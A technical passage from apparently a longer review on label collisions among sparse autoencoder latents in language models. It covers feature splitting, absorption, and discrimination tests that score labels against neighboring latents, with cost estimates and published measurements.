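The clearest near-duplicates come from dictionaries of different sizes. Leask and colleagues show a pair of latents with a decoder cosine of 0.99, one from a GPT-2 Small dictionary of 768 latents and the other from a dictionary of 1,536 trained at the same layer. An earlier post, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* by Bussmann and Leask, identifies them as latent 0 and latent 1290. Both fire strongly on the word "with" and promote similar tokens, so an explainer would be right to give them the same label.

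Such matches are common. In the same post, 879 of the 1,536 latents in the larger dictionary have a decoder cosine similarity above 0.7 with some latent in the smaller one. These include parts of split latents as well as near-copies, so not all of them are duplicates. Still, labels pooled from several dictionary sizes should contain many collisions that better labelling cannot remove.

Full duplicates should be rarer inside one dictionary. Zhang and Wang point out that two latents with the same encoder weights fire on the same inputs with the same strength. A single latent could replace both by adding the sum of their decoder directions, so the reconstruction would need one fewer active latent. Training therefore creates pressure to remove such pairs, but no comparable pressure to remove two latents that add the same direction at different times.

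Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and varied only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both. Only 42 percent of latents met this test for a pair of the Pythia SAEs, and about 30 percent did for SAEs of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. In one well-matched pair, both labels describe adverbs of frequency such as "often". A maintainer can link pairs like this but has to relabel most of a retrained dictionary from scratch. Latent numbers don't correspond across seeds.

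### Feature splitting

Leask and colleagues recount an early example of splitting from Bricken and colleagues (2023). A latent for base64 text (binary data written as letters and digits) became three latents in a larger SAE, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text. A label such as "base64 text" would be true of all three.

Bussmann and Leask report that a weekday latent in their dictionary of 768 latents corresponds to latents for individual days in a dictionary of 49,152, which also has latents for several days at once. An explainer might well label both a Monday latent and a Tuesday latent "days of the week", although a few texts from each would show the difference.

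Suvorikova and colleagues model an idealized split in which the siblings have the same decoder direction and divide the broad latent's inputs among themselves, so their decoder cosine is 1 and their firing overlap is 0. Real siblings don't match this exactly. Zhang and Wang measured two latents in a dictionary for Pythia-160M, one for the definite article and one for possessives such as "whose" and "'s". The latents have a decoder cosine of 0.74. In the sample, they fired 316 and 57 times but only 7 times together, which gives a Jaccard similarity of 0.019.

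Zhang and Wang call this arrangement feature sharding. The term applies to a pair of latents in one dictionary, whether or not a smaller dictionary has a single latent that covers both. In either case, the remedy is to keep the shared concept in both labels and add to each the context that distinguishes its latent.

Leask and colleagues found latents in larger dictionaries that each closely match several latents in a smaller one, so splitting does not always form a tree. In their example, a small dictionary has latents for "blue" and "square", and a larger one has a latent for "blue square". Labels that mention only color would then collide across latents for blue squares, blue circles and blue triangles because they leave out the shape.

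### Broad latents, narrow latents and absorption

In the simplest case, a broad latent fires wherever a narrow one does. Clarke and colleagues describe several latents in Gemma-2-2b that fire on the word "of". Latent 12257 fires in every case they examined, while latent 15441 responds to phrases like "some of" and latent 12649 to phrases like "all of". An explainer that attended only to the active token could label all three "the word 'of'". That label suits latent 12257 but should change for the other two.

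Absorption makes a broad latent harder to describe. Chanin and colleagues introduced the term in 2024 for a broad latent that does not fire on some cases it would be expected to cover because a more specific latent fires there. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a latent for numerical quantities that stops firing on dates and percentages once the dictionary has separate latents for them. If all of these latents are labeled "numbers", the broad one needs a label that excludes dates and percentages, and the narrow ones need labels that say which of the two they cover.

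*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, uses a two-latent model to show why training can favor this. Suppose the language model represents "starts with s" by a direction $\mathbf{w}_1$ and the word "short" by a perpendicular direction $\mathbf{w}_2$ of the same length. The word "short" produces the activation $\mathbf{w}_1 + \mathbf{w}_2$. An SAE could reconstruct this activation with two active latents, one for each direction. It could also give the "short" latent the direction $\mathbf{w}_1 + \mathbf{w}_2$ and leave the "starts with s" latent inactive, which reconstructs the activation equally well with only one active latent.

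In this model, absorption raises the decoder cosine between the two latents from 0 to $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71, and reduces their overlap to zero. An absorbed pair therefore looks like a pair of split siblings on those two measurements. The exclusive texts distinguish the two cases, because in an absorbed pair the broad latent covers the whole concept except for a gap.

A real case may have a much lower cosine. In the survey's "short" example, the latent for the word has a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction that a classifier learned for the first letter. Removing that direction from the latent removed the effect, which is good evidence of absorption, but only for one latent in one dictionary. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) accepts an even lower cosine. It counts a case as full absorption if the main latents for a letter are inactive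 and another latent, with a cosine of at least 0.025, supplies at least 40 percent of the activation's component along the letter's direction. A search for neighbors by decoder cosine alone would miss many such latents.

A latent can fail to fire on tokens that fit its label for reasons other than absorption. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) found that how often a letter's latent missed its tokens was only weakly correlated with the absorption rate (0.15). The correlation rose to 0.95 when the count included only misses where another latent fired instead, provided that latent was associated with the letter and was not simply a subset of the first. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) studied latents that stop firing when a prompt becomes more specific, for example when it gains an adjective. The pattern was much the same in Matryoshka SAEs,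 which are designed to reduce absorption, so absorption is probably not the main reason these latents stop firing.

The narrow latent may also fire on tokens that don't fit the broad latent's label. In *A Geometric View*, one absorbing latent fires on 4,379 tokens, and only 56 percent of them start with "s". A label like "some words starting with s" would be wrong for the other 44 percent. It is safer to write the narrow latent's label from all of its own texts and then add the exception to the broad latent's label.

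### The same inputs with different effects

Labels usually describe the inputs that activate a latent, so two latents can share an accurate label and still do different things. For example, earlier work found latents tied to the first letter of the current token, while *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found latents that raise or lower the likelihood of next tokens with a particular first letter. It identified 114 of these at layer 25 by their output tokens. A label such as "words starting with s" could describe either type, so it should specify whether the letter belongs to the current token or the next one.

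Adding the output role to the label fixes such a pair, for instance "plural subjects; promotes plural verbs". But *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that a latent can also change which positions the next layer attends to without matching any recognizable token at the input or the output. Two latents with similar texts and similar promoted tokens may therefore differ, and only an intervention on the model, such as steering, would reveal the difference.

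Combining both roles in a single score can mislead as well. Suvorikova and colleagues define causal similarity by removing each latent's contribution from the same texts and comparing the changes in the model's output. If the rest of the model is treated as linear, the score is a product,

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_i f_j]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_i^2]\,\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]}} \cdot \cos(\mathbf{G}\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{G}\mathbf{d}_j),$$

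where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over tokens and the matrix $\mathbf{G}$ turns a change in the activation into a change in the output. The first factor measures how much the latents fire together and the second how similarly they affect the output. Two split siblings that never fire together get a score of 0 even if their effects are identical.

Zhang and Wang avoided this difficulty with their latents for articles and possessives. They scaled the two decoder directions to the same length and added each one in 18 prompts where neither latent was active. Both directions raised the score of the same preselected next token, and the two changes in output had a cosine similarity of 0.94. The test covered few prompts, but it suggests that these latents respond to different inputs and affect the output in nearly the same way.

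### The same concept at several layers

Labels also recur across layers. Clarke and colleagues found that layer 18 of the same model has a group similar to their "of" latents. Firing overlap is the best measure for comparing latents across layers, because they can be compared on the same tokens. Decoder cosine is harder to interpret, since the model may represent a concept differently in different layers.

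Paulo and Belrose learned from Gemma Scope's developers that all its SAEs started from the same random seed, and they suspect that this helped other researchers match latents between neighboring layers. A high decoder cosine between latents in different layers of Gemma Scope may therefore partly reflect the shared seed.

If the firing patterns match, the latents can keep the same label, as long as the layer always appears beside it. It is still worth checking which tokens each latent promotes, because a latent near the end of the model may affect the output more directly than one in the middle.

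### Three pairs and three decisions

The shared labels in this table and the measurements marked with a dagger (†) are invented for illustration. The other entries for "with" come from Bussmann and Leask, and those for "determiners" come from Zhang and Wang.

| Shared label and latents | Decoder cosine | Jaccard similarity | Texts on which only one fires | Promoted tokens or output effect | Decision |
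|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the word 'with'": latents 0 and 1290, from two dictionary sizes at one layer | 0.99 | 0.90† | No clear difference† | Similar | Cross-reference |
| "determiners": latents 41902 and 46571, from one dictionary | 0.74 | 0.019 | "the" for one; "whose" and "'s" for the other | Similar effect in a small test | Relabel both |
| "plural nouns": latents at layers 8 and 10 of one model | 0.55† | 0.75† | No clear difference† | Mostly the same† | Leave alone |

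For the two latents labeled "with", which come from different dictionaries, a cross-reference lets a search show one result and mention the other. Merging the entries would save space but lose information, because a researcher who works with only one dictionary needs its latent number. Merging makes more sense for near-duplicates within one dictionary, but only in the label index, since both latents still contribute to the reconstruction.

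The two "determiners" latents need new labels such as "definite articles" and "possessive determiners". Their similar effect on the output is worth recording, but it does not justify keeping the old label. The "plural nouns" pair can keep its label because readers can already tell the two latents apart by layer number. If the exclusive texts had shown that one of them fires mainly in algebra, the pair would have needed relabeling.

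### A fault of the label or a fact about the dictionary

McCann calls collision a property of the labels, not the dictionary, but leaves it to later work to separate "benign" collisions from "pernicious" ones.

There is a good case that many colliding labels are accurate. Zhang and Wang imagine a dictionary with several latents for color that all add the same direction, though each fires only in some unrelated context, such as a particular sentence structure. "Color" would be the right label for what each contributes, and a label that stressed the context could make one concept look like several. This kind of redundancy also seems common among the latents that matter most. In the median SAE they tested, the quarter of latents with the largest average share of the activation had 1.64 times as many close decoder neighbors as the average active latent. *C²R* (2026) likewise treats splitting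 and absorption as forms of redundancy among latents, and proposes to fix it in training.

Instability across seeds strengthens this case. If another training run would have divided color differently, a detailed label may describe an accident of the run that produced the latent rather than a distinction in the language model. Paulo and Belrose did not test whether the boundaries between split siblings move between runs, but the low rates of shared latents they found make it plausible.

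In the comparison by He and colleagues, changing only the explainer more than halved the rate of similar labels on distant latents, which redundancy in the dictionary cannot explain. It is harder to settle whether the labels are also at fault when neighboring latents share one. The best evidence that they are comes from McCann's corpus, where annotators noted differences between "plural nouns" latents but left them out of the labels. Even if such a difference is an accident of training, it determines when the latent fires in the dictionary that people are using.

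Both sides can be right about the same pair, because often one is describing the latents' inputs and the other their outputs. The article and possessive latents have nearly the same effect on the model's output but activate on different words. Whether their shared label does harm depends on the task. Someone steering the model might get much the same result from either latent. But someone who switches off the article latent to remove "determiners" would leave the possessive latent active on "whose", and someone who monitors only the possessive latent would miss nearly every "the".

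A collision is harmless if choosing the other latent would not change the result of the task. A public label set serves people with many different tasks, so if people can see a difference in when the two latents fire, its maintainers should treat the shared label as faulty, even when the latents have the same effect on the output. They can record that shared effect in a cross-reference so that the information isn't lost.

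Nobody appears to have run these measurements on a random sample of latents that share a label, so we don't know how many collisions are harmless. Zhang and Wang's percentages come closest, but they describe pairs with similar decoder directions, whatever their labels. Their categories may also group together pairs with different causes. Zhang and Wang associate absorption with pairs in which one latent fires mostly where the other also fires. But under full absorption the two latents never fire together on the absorbed cases, so some absorbed pairs are probably among the 21.5 percent that fire separately.

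## Testing whether a label picks out its latent among its neighbors

After replacing a shared label with two new ones, a maintainer still needs to check whether the new labels distinguish the latents. Different wording does not guarantee that they do, as the five coffee latents with different descriptions showed. A more direct check is to collect texts on which only one of the two latents fires and see whether a judge given one latent's label can pick out that latent's texts. McCann proposed a score based on this idea but did not run it, and apparently no later paper has either. The published results come from similar tests.

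### Why random texts are too easy

A detection test normally uses texts on which the latent fires and random texts on which it does not. Suppose that ten latents in a dictionary each fire on a different 0.1 percent of excerpts, and that the same label is exactly true of all ten. The label covers 1 percent of excerpts. If a perfect judge tested the label for one of these latents on 100 active and 100 random inactive excerpts, it would accept every active excerpt and wrongly accept about one of the inactive ones. The label would score about 0.995, even though only one in ten of the excerpts that fit it activates the latent.

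These firing rates are realistic. Paulo and colleagues note that most latents are active in less than 0.1 percent of their data. To expose a label like this one, the test needs hard negatives, such as texts on which a neighbor fires but the latent does not.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), random baseline SAEs had an automated interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. A high average score is therefore weak evidence that training found meaningful latents, which is a separate question from whether the labels tell those latents apart.

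### What the invariance proposition proves

McCann states the problem with detection scores as a proposition. Let $T$ be a set of test texts, and suppose that latents $f$ and $g$ have the same label and fire on exactly the same texts in $T$. Then any score $S$ that depends only on the label and on which texts in $T$ activate the latent must be equal for both:

$$S(f, E(f), T) = S(g, E(g), T).$$

The proof takes one line, since everything that goes into the score is the same for the two latents.

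The proposition follows almost entirely from the assumption that the two latents fire identically. If they fire on the same texts, no label could separate them on those texts, so the detection score is hardly at fault for failing to. Latents worth telling apart fire on different texts, and the proposition does not apply to them. McCann calls the assumption strong, but the paper's list of contributions describes detection scores as invariant when any "collision-equivalent" latent replaces another. If "collision-equivalent" means only that the labels match, that claim is too broad. A latent for numbers and a latent for commas would get very different detection scores if both had the label "numbers".

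A weaker result holds when the firing patterns only overlap. The judge sees nothing but the label and the text, so a consistent judge gives the same answers for two latents with the same label. If the score is the share of correct answers, it can differ between the latents only because of texts on which exactly one of them fires. With $A_f$ and $A_g$ as the sets of texts in $T$ that activate each latent, and $\triangle$ for the texts in one set but not the other,

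$$|S(f, E(f), T) - S(g, E(g), T)| \le \frac{|A_f \,\triangle\, A_g|}{|T|}.$$

If two latents disagree on 10 of 200 texts, their scores can differ by at most 0.05. This bound applies only if both latents are tested on the same texts, but in practice each latent usually has its own set.

McCann relies on a less formal version of this argument. Experts would be unlikely to give two latents the same label unless they fired in similar places, so detection scores within a collision cluster should be highly correlated. Split siblings, however, can share a label without firing in similar places. The latents for articles and possessives from the previous section almost never fire together, but "determiners" describes both, so both could still get high detection scores.

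The most useful part of the argument needs no assumption about firing patterns. With random negatives, a detection score depends on one latent's label and activations. Adding a hundred latents with the same label to the dictionary would not change the score, so it cannot measure how well the label singles out its latent. McCann makes a similar argument about fuzzing and steering scores. Steering scores come closer to identifying a latent because they test its effect on the output, but one label may still correctly predict the effects of several related latents.

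McCann also expects that explainers under pressure to score well will produce generic labels that are true of a whole cluster. That pressure exists only if the scores feed back into the explainer, which doesn't happen in a pipeline that writes one label and scores it afterwards. However, Paulo and colleagues suggest using scores to train explainers.

### How discrimination scoring works

McCann's discrimination score compares a latent with several named neighbors. For a latent $f$ with label $E(f)$, the procedure is as follows.

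1. Run a reference corpus through the model and record where each latent fires.
2. Choose $k$ neighbors, the latents whose firing has the highest Jaccard similarity to that of $f$.
3. For each neighbor $g$, draw $m$ pairs of texts. In each pair, only $f$ fires on $t^+$ and only $g$ fires on $t^-$.
4. Give the judge the label $E(f)$ and each text, and record the probability $J$ that the judge assigns to the latent firing.
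5. Count the pair as correct if $t^+$ gets the higher probability, and average the share of correct pairs over the neighbors.

In symbols, with $\mathcal{D}(f)$ for the set of neighbors,

$$S_{\text{disc}}(f, E(f)) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{g \in \mathcal{D}(f)} \Pr\big[J(t^+, E(f)) > J(t^-, E(f))\big].$$

A label that always leads the judge to the right text scores 1, and a judge that guessed would score about 0.5.

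In this invented example, the target latent fires on plural nouns in algebra, and its neighbor fires on plural nouns that are the subject of a sentence. Both fire in sentences such as "The roots are real". Each cell in the last two columns gives the judge's probability for the target's text and then for the neighbor's text.

| Text on which only the target fires | Text on which only the neighbor fires | Label "plural nouns" | Label "plural nouns in algebra" |
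|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply both polynomials by x. | The dogs were asleep. | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.95, 0.10 |
| Solve for the roots. | Taxes rose in March. | 0.85, 0.90 | 0.90, 0.15 |
| We collect the coefficients. | Her sisters live nearby. | 0.90, 0.85 | 0.90, 0.05 |
| This matrix has two eigenvectors. | The angles of a triangle sum to 180 degrees. | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.80, 0.85 |

The specific label gets three of the four pairs right and scores 0.75. It fails on the last pair because the judge mistakes a sentence about geometry for one about algebra. The vague label gets one pair right and one wrong, and the other two are ties.

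Ties matter because the formula counts a pair as correct only if the target's text gets a strictly higher probability. The vague label therefore scores 0.25, which would suggest that it describes the neighbor better than the target. If each tie counts as half a correct pair, the label scores 0.5, as it should. McCann says a label true of both latents should score about 0.5, but this requires either half credit for ties or a judge that never produces them.

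Ties are especially common if the judge answers only yes or no, as in the detection prompt of Paulo and colleagues. Without half credit for ties, a judge that answers yes to every text would give the label "plural nouns" a score of 0. With half credit, a yes-or-no judge can still produce a useful score, which equals the average of the share of the target's texts that it accepts and the share of the neighbor's texts that it rejects.

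When two latents $f$ and $g$ have exactly the same label, their scores against each other add up to exactly 1, with half credit for ties. Testing $g$ against $f$ uses the same pairs of texts as testing $f$ against $g$, with the roles reversed. Because the label is the same, the judge's probabilities are too, so every pair that is correct for one latent is wrong for the other. The scores add up to 1 however little the firing patterns overlap, as long as each latent fires without the other on some texts.

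Two latents with the same label can never both score well when tested against each other, so there is no need to run a judge to confirm it. The test can still help decide which label to change. Scores of 0.8 and 0.2 would show that the shared label fits the first latent and that the second needs a new one.

### How many pairs a reliable score needs

McCann's cost estimate assumes eight neighbors and four pairs for each, or 32 pairs in all. If the pairs were independent and each had an even chance of being correct, the standard error would be

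$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{32}} \approx 0.09.$$

A label that did not separate the latents would score between about 0.33 and 0.67 in 95 percent of such tests, so a score of 0.62 does not show that a label works. The real uncertainty may be larger, because a program will often use the same text in several pairs, so one odd text can affect them all.

Errors of this size nearly cancel out when averaged over a thousand latents, so thirty-two pairs per latent are plenty for comparing two explainers on a whole dictionary. They are too few for deciding whether to rewrite one label. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes about 100 pairs.

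Averaging over neighbors can hide the collision that the test is meant to find. A label that separates its latent perfectly from seven neighbors but not at all from the eighth has an expected score of 0.94. It makes sense to report the lowest score against any single neighbor as well, but four pairs per neighbor are too few to measure it reliably. Even if a label has a 90 percent chance of getting each pair right, there is about a 35 percent chance that its score against at least one of the eight neighbors will be 0.5 or less. The neighbors with the lowest scores need a second test with fresh pairs before anyone changes the label.

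### When one latent never fires alone

Testing a latent's label against a neighbor requires texts on which the latent fires and the neighbor does not. For some pairs, one of the two latents has no such texts. For example, latent 12257 fires broadly on the word "of", including in phrases like "some of" that activate latent 15441, so there may be no texts on which latent 15441 fires without latent 12257.

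Skipping such neighbors would leave out some of the most confusable ones. It is better to draw $t^+$ from texts on which both latents fire and $t^-$ from texts on which only the broad one does. A label that mentions "some of" should then help the judge choose the right text, while the label "the word 'of'" should score about 0.5. This change does not work for testing the broad latent's label, which can be accurate without excluding "some of". In that case, the maintainer should just record that the broad latent fires wherever the narrow one does.

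Near-duplicate latents cause a milder form of the problem, and choosing neighbors by Jaccard similarity favors such pairs. When two latents have a Jaccard similarity of 0.9, only a tenth of the texts that activate at least one of them activate just one. In many of those texts, the inactive latent may have barely missed its threshold, and a judge can't be expected to predict that from a label. One remedy is to use only texts on which the active latent fires fairly strongly, for example above its median activation.

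Short excerpts provide more usable texts for the test than long passages, where both latents will often fire somewhere. The program should still compute the Jaccard similarity from individual tokens, because two latents may often fire in the same excerpt only when their subjects occur together, and a judge could easily tell their labels apart.

### Which neighbors to include

Jaccard similarity misses latents that split from the same feature. The article latent and the possessive latent have close decoder directions, but neither is likely to be among the other's eight nearest neighbors by firing. Paulo and colleagues suggest using latents with similar decoder directions to find counterexamples. They cite feature splitting as the reason, but did not include this test in their own scores.

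Decoder directions are also not enough on their own, because absorption can leave related latents with a low cosine. Neither measure reliably finds latents that merely have similar labels. The test should cover those latents even if they have little else in common, because anyone who searches by label will see them together in the results.

A reasonable test set combines a few neighbors chosen by firing overlap, a few by decoder cosine and a few by label similarity, all from the same dictionary. If it included latents from other layers, the nearest neighbors might all be versions of the same concept, and a good label would score about 0.5. Each kind of neighbor should be scored separately because low scores have different implications. A low score against neighbors chosen by label similarity is mainly a problem for search, while a low score against neighbors chosen by firing overlap suggests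 that the label omits an important condition.

McCann conjectures that labels would rank in much the same order whichever neighbors the test uses, but did not check. One reason to doubt this is that the label "determiners" might separate the article latent from every latent that often fires on the same tokens, yet fail to separate it from the possessive latent, since possessives are determiners too. Until someone tests the conjecture, scores from different kinds of neighbor are not comparable.

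### What the test costs

A discrimination score with eight neighbors and four pairs per neighbor uses 32 pairs, or 64 texts. When Paulo and colleagues compared ways of writing labels, their detection tests used 200 texts per latent, 100 active and 100 inactive. The discrimination score therefore uses about a third as many texts. McCann says it takes roughly 32 times as much computation as a detection score, which greatly overstates the difference from detection tests as people run them. That factor would be right only if a detection score needed a single pair.

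The number of input tokens also depends on how many texts go into each prompt. Paulo and colleagues put five texts in a prompt and estimate 17,000 input tokens per 100 texts, of which 11,900 could come from a cache. If the cached part is the fixed instructions and examples, each prompt has about 600 tokens of overhead and each text adds about 50. Judging the discrimination score's 64 texts one at a time would then take about 41,000 tokens, only about 1.2 times the 34,000 needed for the detection test's 200 texts.

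Paulo and colleagues estimate that detection on 100,000 latents costs $588, with 100 texts per latent and Llama 70B as the judge. At that rate, judging 64 texts for each of the 16,384 latents in a small Gemma Scope dictionary would cost about $60. For the price of Paulo and colleagues' 200-text detection test, a maintainer could judge 100 pairs, enough for a standard error of about 0.05.

These figures cover only the judge. The program must also record activations for the whole dictionary on the same corpus and find texts on which exactly one latent of each pair fires. Rare latents may need a very large corpus. A maintainer can reduce the number of judgments by reusing answers, since the judge's probability for a text depends on the label and the text but not on the neighbor. If the test uses the same four target texts for all eight neighbors, it needs 36 judgments instead of 64, but the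 score then depends heavily on those four texts.

### Dividing the detection score by cluster size

McCann offers a cheaper alternative, which divides the detection score by the size of the collision cluster:

$$S_{\text{adj}}(f, E(f)) = \frac{S_{\text{det}}(f, E(f))}{|C_E(f)|}.$$

It needs no new judge calls. In the human-labeled corpus, it would divide the score of every "plural nouns" latent by 101.

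The penalty $1/|C_E(f)|$ has a sensible interpretation as the chance of guessing the right latent from its label. But a judge that guesses already gets a detection score of about 0.5, so a useless label can rank above an accurate one. An accurate label with a detection score of 0.95 that two latents share gets an adjusted score of 0.475, while a useless label that only one latent has gets 0.5. Replacing $S_{\text{det}}$ with $2S_{\text{det}} - 1$ would correct this, because the useless label would then score 0 and the accurate one 0.45.

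The correction does not help with near collisions. The four derivatives latents have four different labels, so none of their scores would fall. An explainer could also avoid the penalty by adding an arbitrary word to each label. And a label's score would fall whenever someone added another layer to the set that had a latent with the same label, even if the label still worked perfectly within its own dictionary.

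For most purposes, reporting the detection score and the cluster size separately is better than combining them, because a maintainer can then see whether a label is inaccurate or merely shared. The discrimination test takes more work, but it measures how well a judge can use the label to tell the latent from its neighbors, so rewording the label raises the score only if it helps the judge.

### Measured results with neighbors' texts

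The closest published measurement to a discrimination score is in an appendix of *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026). Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on the middle layer of several language models and, for each of eight of those models, tested labels for a random sample of 100 active latents. An explainer model wrote a one-sentence description of each latent from up to 30 excerpts spanning its range of activation strengths. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was the explainer and Mistral-Small-24B the judge in one run, and they swapped roles in the other.

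The judge scored up to 50 excerpts on which the latent fires and a comparison set on which it doesn't. The comparison set was either 50 random excerpts or up to 50 excerpts on which a latent with a similar decoder direction fires. Delisle and Tan measured the result by AUROC, the probability that the judge scores a random active excerpt higher than a random excerpt from the comparison set. As with the discrimination score, 0.5 is chance.

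| Model | Qwen explains, random texts | Qwen explains, neighbors' texts | Mistral explains, random texts | Mistral explains, neighbors' texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 | 0.714 | 0.672 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.723 | 0.641 | 0.704 | 0.638 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.773 | 0.668 | 0.734 | 0.665 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.812 | 0.700 | 0.791 | 0.713 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.789 | 0.670 | 0.764 | 0.673 |
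| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.819 | 0.675 | 0.783 | 0.691 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.832 | 0.708 | 0.786 | 0.705 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.833 | 0.675 | 0.777 | 0.675 |
| Mean of the eight | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.68 |

The score falls in all sixteen comparisons, by 0.04 to 0.16. With Qwen as the explainer, the mean drops from 0.79 to 0.68, which removes about two fifths of the margin above chance. The labels still help the judge tell neighbors apart, but much less than the usual score suggests.

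Random texts can also give a misleading comparison between models. With Qwen as the explainer, Gemma-2-9B scores highest of the eight models on random texts but slightly below GPT-2 on neighbors' texts. But some differences between models are too small to interpret, and the paper gives no margin of error for the drop from random to neighbors' texts.

The result does not seem to depend on one way of training the SAEs. Delisle and Tan trained a second set after removing the direction that accounts for most of the variation in each model's activations. With Qwen as the explainer, random latents from these SAEs averaged 0.78 on random texts and 0.68 on neighbors' texts, almost the same as in the first set.

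Delisle and Tan's results for the latents whose removal most damages the model's predictions are harder to interpret. In GPT-2, with Qwen as the explainer, the top 100 scored 0.47 on random texts, which is worse than guessing, and 0.41 on neighbors' texts. Many of the top latents in that SAE jointly reconstruct the dominant direction, and when Delisle and Tan removed that direction before training, the top 100 scored 0.73 on random texts. A maintainer who tested only the top latents could therefore mistake the effect of this direction for a failure to distinguish neighbors.

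The setup differs from McCann's in a few ways. Neighbors are latents with similar decoder directions, but the paper does not give the cutoff for "similar". The neighbor may also fire on some of the active excerpts. The SAEs were small, with four latents per activation dimension. A large public dictionary would probably contain closer neighbors, which could make the drop larger, but nobody appears to have measured the drop in one.

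### Swapping labels between neighbors

Another way to test a label is to swap in a neighbor's label. A maintainer scores a latent's texts once with its own label and once with the neighbor's. If the two scores are nearly equal, the labels are interchangeable for that latent. An existing detection pipeline can run this swap test unchanged, with one extra detection test per neighbor.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison as a baseline in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained language models to describe latents directly from their decoder directions, and tested whether these models did better than copying the label of the training-set latent with the most similar direction. They used Neuronpedia's labels for Llama Scope dictionaries with about 131,000 latents per layer, and held out 1,550 latents for testing. The training set had about 128,000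 latents per layer, so it nearly always included a held-out latent's closest neighbor.

Their main score is stricter than detection. A judge model uses the label to predict how strongly the latent fires on each token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, multiplied by 100. The latents' own labels scored 43.3 on average and the neighbors' labels scored 33.7, about 78 percent as high, with a standard error of 0.8 for each.

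The gap of 9.6 points is too large to be chance, so the labels distinguish these latents from their nearest neighbors to some degree. It also means that most of what a label contributes to the prediction applies to the neighbor too. The average doesn't show how many labels are fully interchangeable, since a few very distinctive labels could account for much of the gap. Li and colleagues also had a language model rate how similar each copied label was to the latent's own label. The average rating was 58.5 out of 100, so many copied labels differed from the originals.

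Labels from the best of the trained models scored 45.6, slightly more than the latents' own labels from Neuronpedia, so the original labels can be improved on. Better original labels could widen the gap in score between the latents' own labels and their neighbors' labels, or narrow it if the better labels were also more general. The baseline searched the whole training set for nearest neighbors, so some may come from other layers, where a shared label may be harmless.

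Swapping labels on only one latent can mislead if one label is simply better written. Suppose latent A scores 0.80 with its own label and 0.70 with latent B's, while latent B scores 0.75 with A's label and 0.68 with its own. A's label scores higher on both latents, so it doesn't distinguish them, although latent A's scores alone would suggest that it does. Scoring both labels on both latents exposes this problem, and the labels separate the latents only if each latent scores higher with its own label.

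The swap test works well with random negatives when the latents fire in different places. A judge given the label "definite articles" would reject most of the possessive latent's texts, so the score would drop sharply. The test works less well when one latent fires everywhere the other does, and elsewhere too. The label "the word 'of'" is true of every text that activates the "some of" latent, and its score rarely drops for being too broad when the negatives are random. The test then needs negatives on which only the broad latent fires.

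### Texts that merely resemble the latent's own

Hard negatives can also be found without a known neighbor. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, use similarity to find sentences that don't activate a latent but are close to ones that do. They argue that generated labels tend to be too broad, and that close negatives are better at revealing this. If a latent fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the label "the word 'stop'" would probably fail such a test, because the close negatives would include other uses of "stop".

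Such a failure shows that the label is too broad but not which other latent it could be confused with. McCann's negatives are texts on which a particular neighbor fires, so a failure identifies the pair of labels that needs changing. The tests can also disagree. Suppose a latent labeled "fruit" fires only on apples and pears, and no other latent fires on other fruit. Sentences about bananas would count against the label in the test by Ma and colleagues. A discrimination test would not detect the fault because no neighbor fires on bananas, but "fruit" may still be good enough to identify the latent.

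The reverse can happen when two latents differ in a way that the similarity measure doesn't capture. A search for sentences close in topic to those that activate an algebra latent might return only sentences about mathematics, while the latent's most confusable neighbor responds to plural grammatical subjects in any kind of text. The search could then miss almost all of the neighbor's texts.

Close negatives need activations for only one latent, so they suit a first check of a new label, or a latent whose neighbors fire too rarely to provide enough texts. If activations for the whole dictionary are already available, a program can record which other latents fire on the close negatives that the judge mistakes for activating texts. Latents that fire on many of these texts are good candidates for a discrimination test.

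### When the label is not at fault

A low discrimination score can come from the judge, the prompt or the latents. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) objects to scoring latents through labels, partly because each choice of prompt and setting is likely to affect the result. It also rejects the assumption that an interpretable latent's meaning must fit into a few words. It defines a latent as interpretable if a person can intuitively grasp what activates it and so separate active from inactive texts.

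One control for the discrimination test is to show the judge several texts from each side of the pair, without the label, and ask it to sort new ones. If the judge succeeds with the examples but fails with the label, the label omits a difference that the judge can recognize, and the maintainer should rewrite it. The examples should also indicate what to add.

If the judge also fails with examples, a new label is unlikely to help it. A stronger model or a person should try the same texts before anyone concludes that the latents have no readable difference. If a person can sort the texts but cannot state the rule briefly, a few contrasting examples beside the label may be more useful than a longer description.

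## Writing labels that take neighbors into account

If a label fails a discrimination test, rerunning the same explainer on the same texts will probably not fix it, because the prompt still contains nothing about the latents that the label should exclude. A maintainer can add silent texts, on which the latent does not fire, to the prompt. These can be chosen at random, for their similarity to texts on which it does fire, or because a particular neighbor fires on them. The maintainer can also label a whole collision cluster in one prompt. A prompt is neighbor-aware in the strict sense only if it contains evidence about particular other latents, so adding random or similar texts is not enough.

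### Random silent texts

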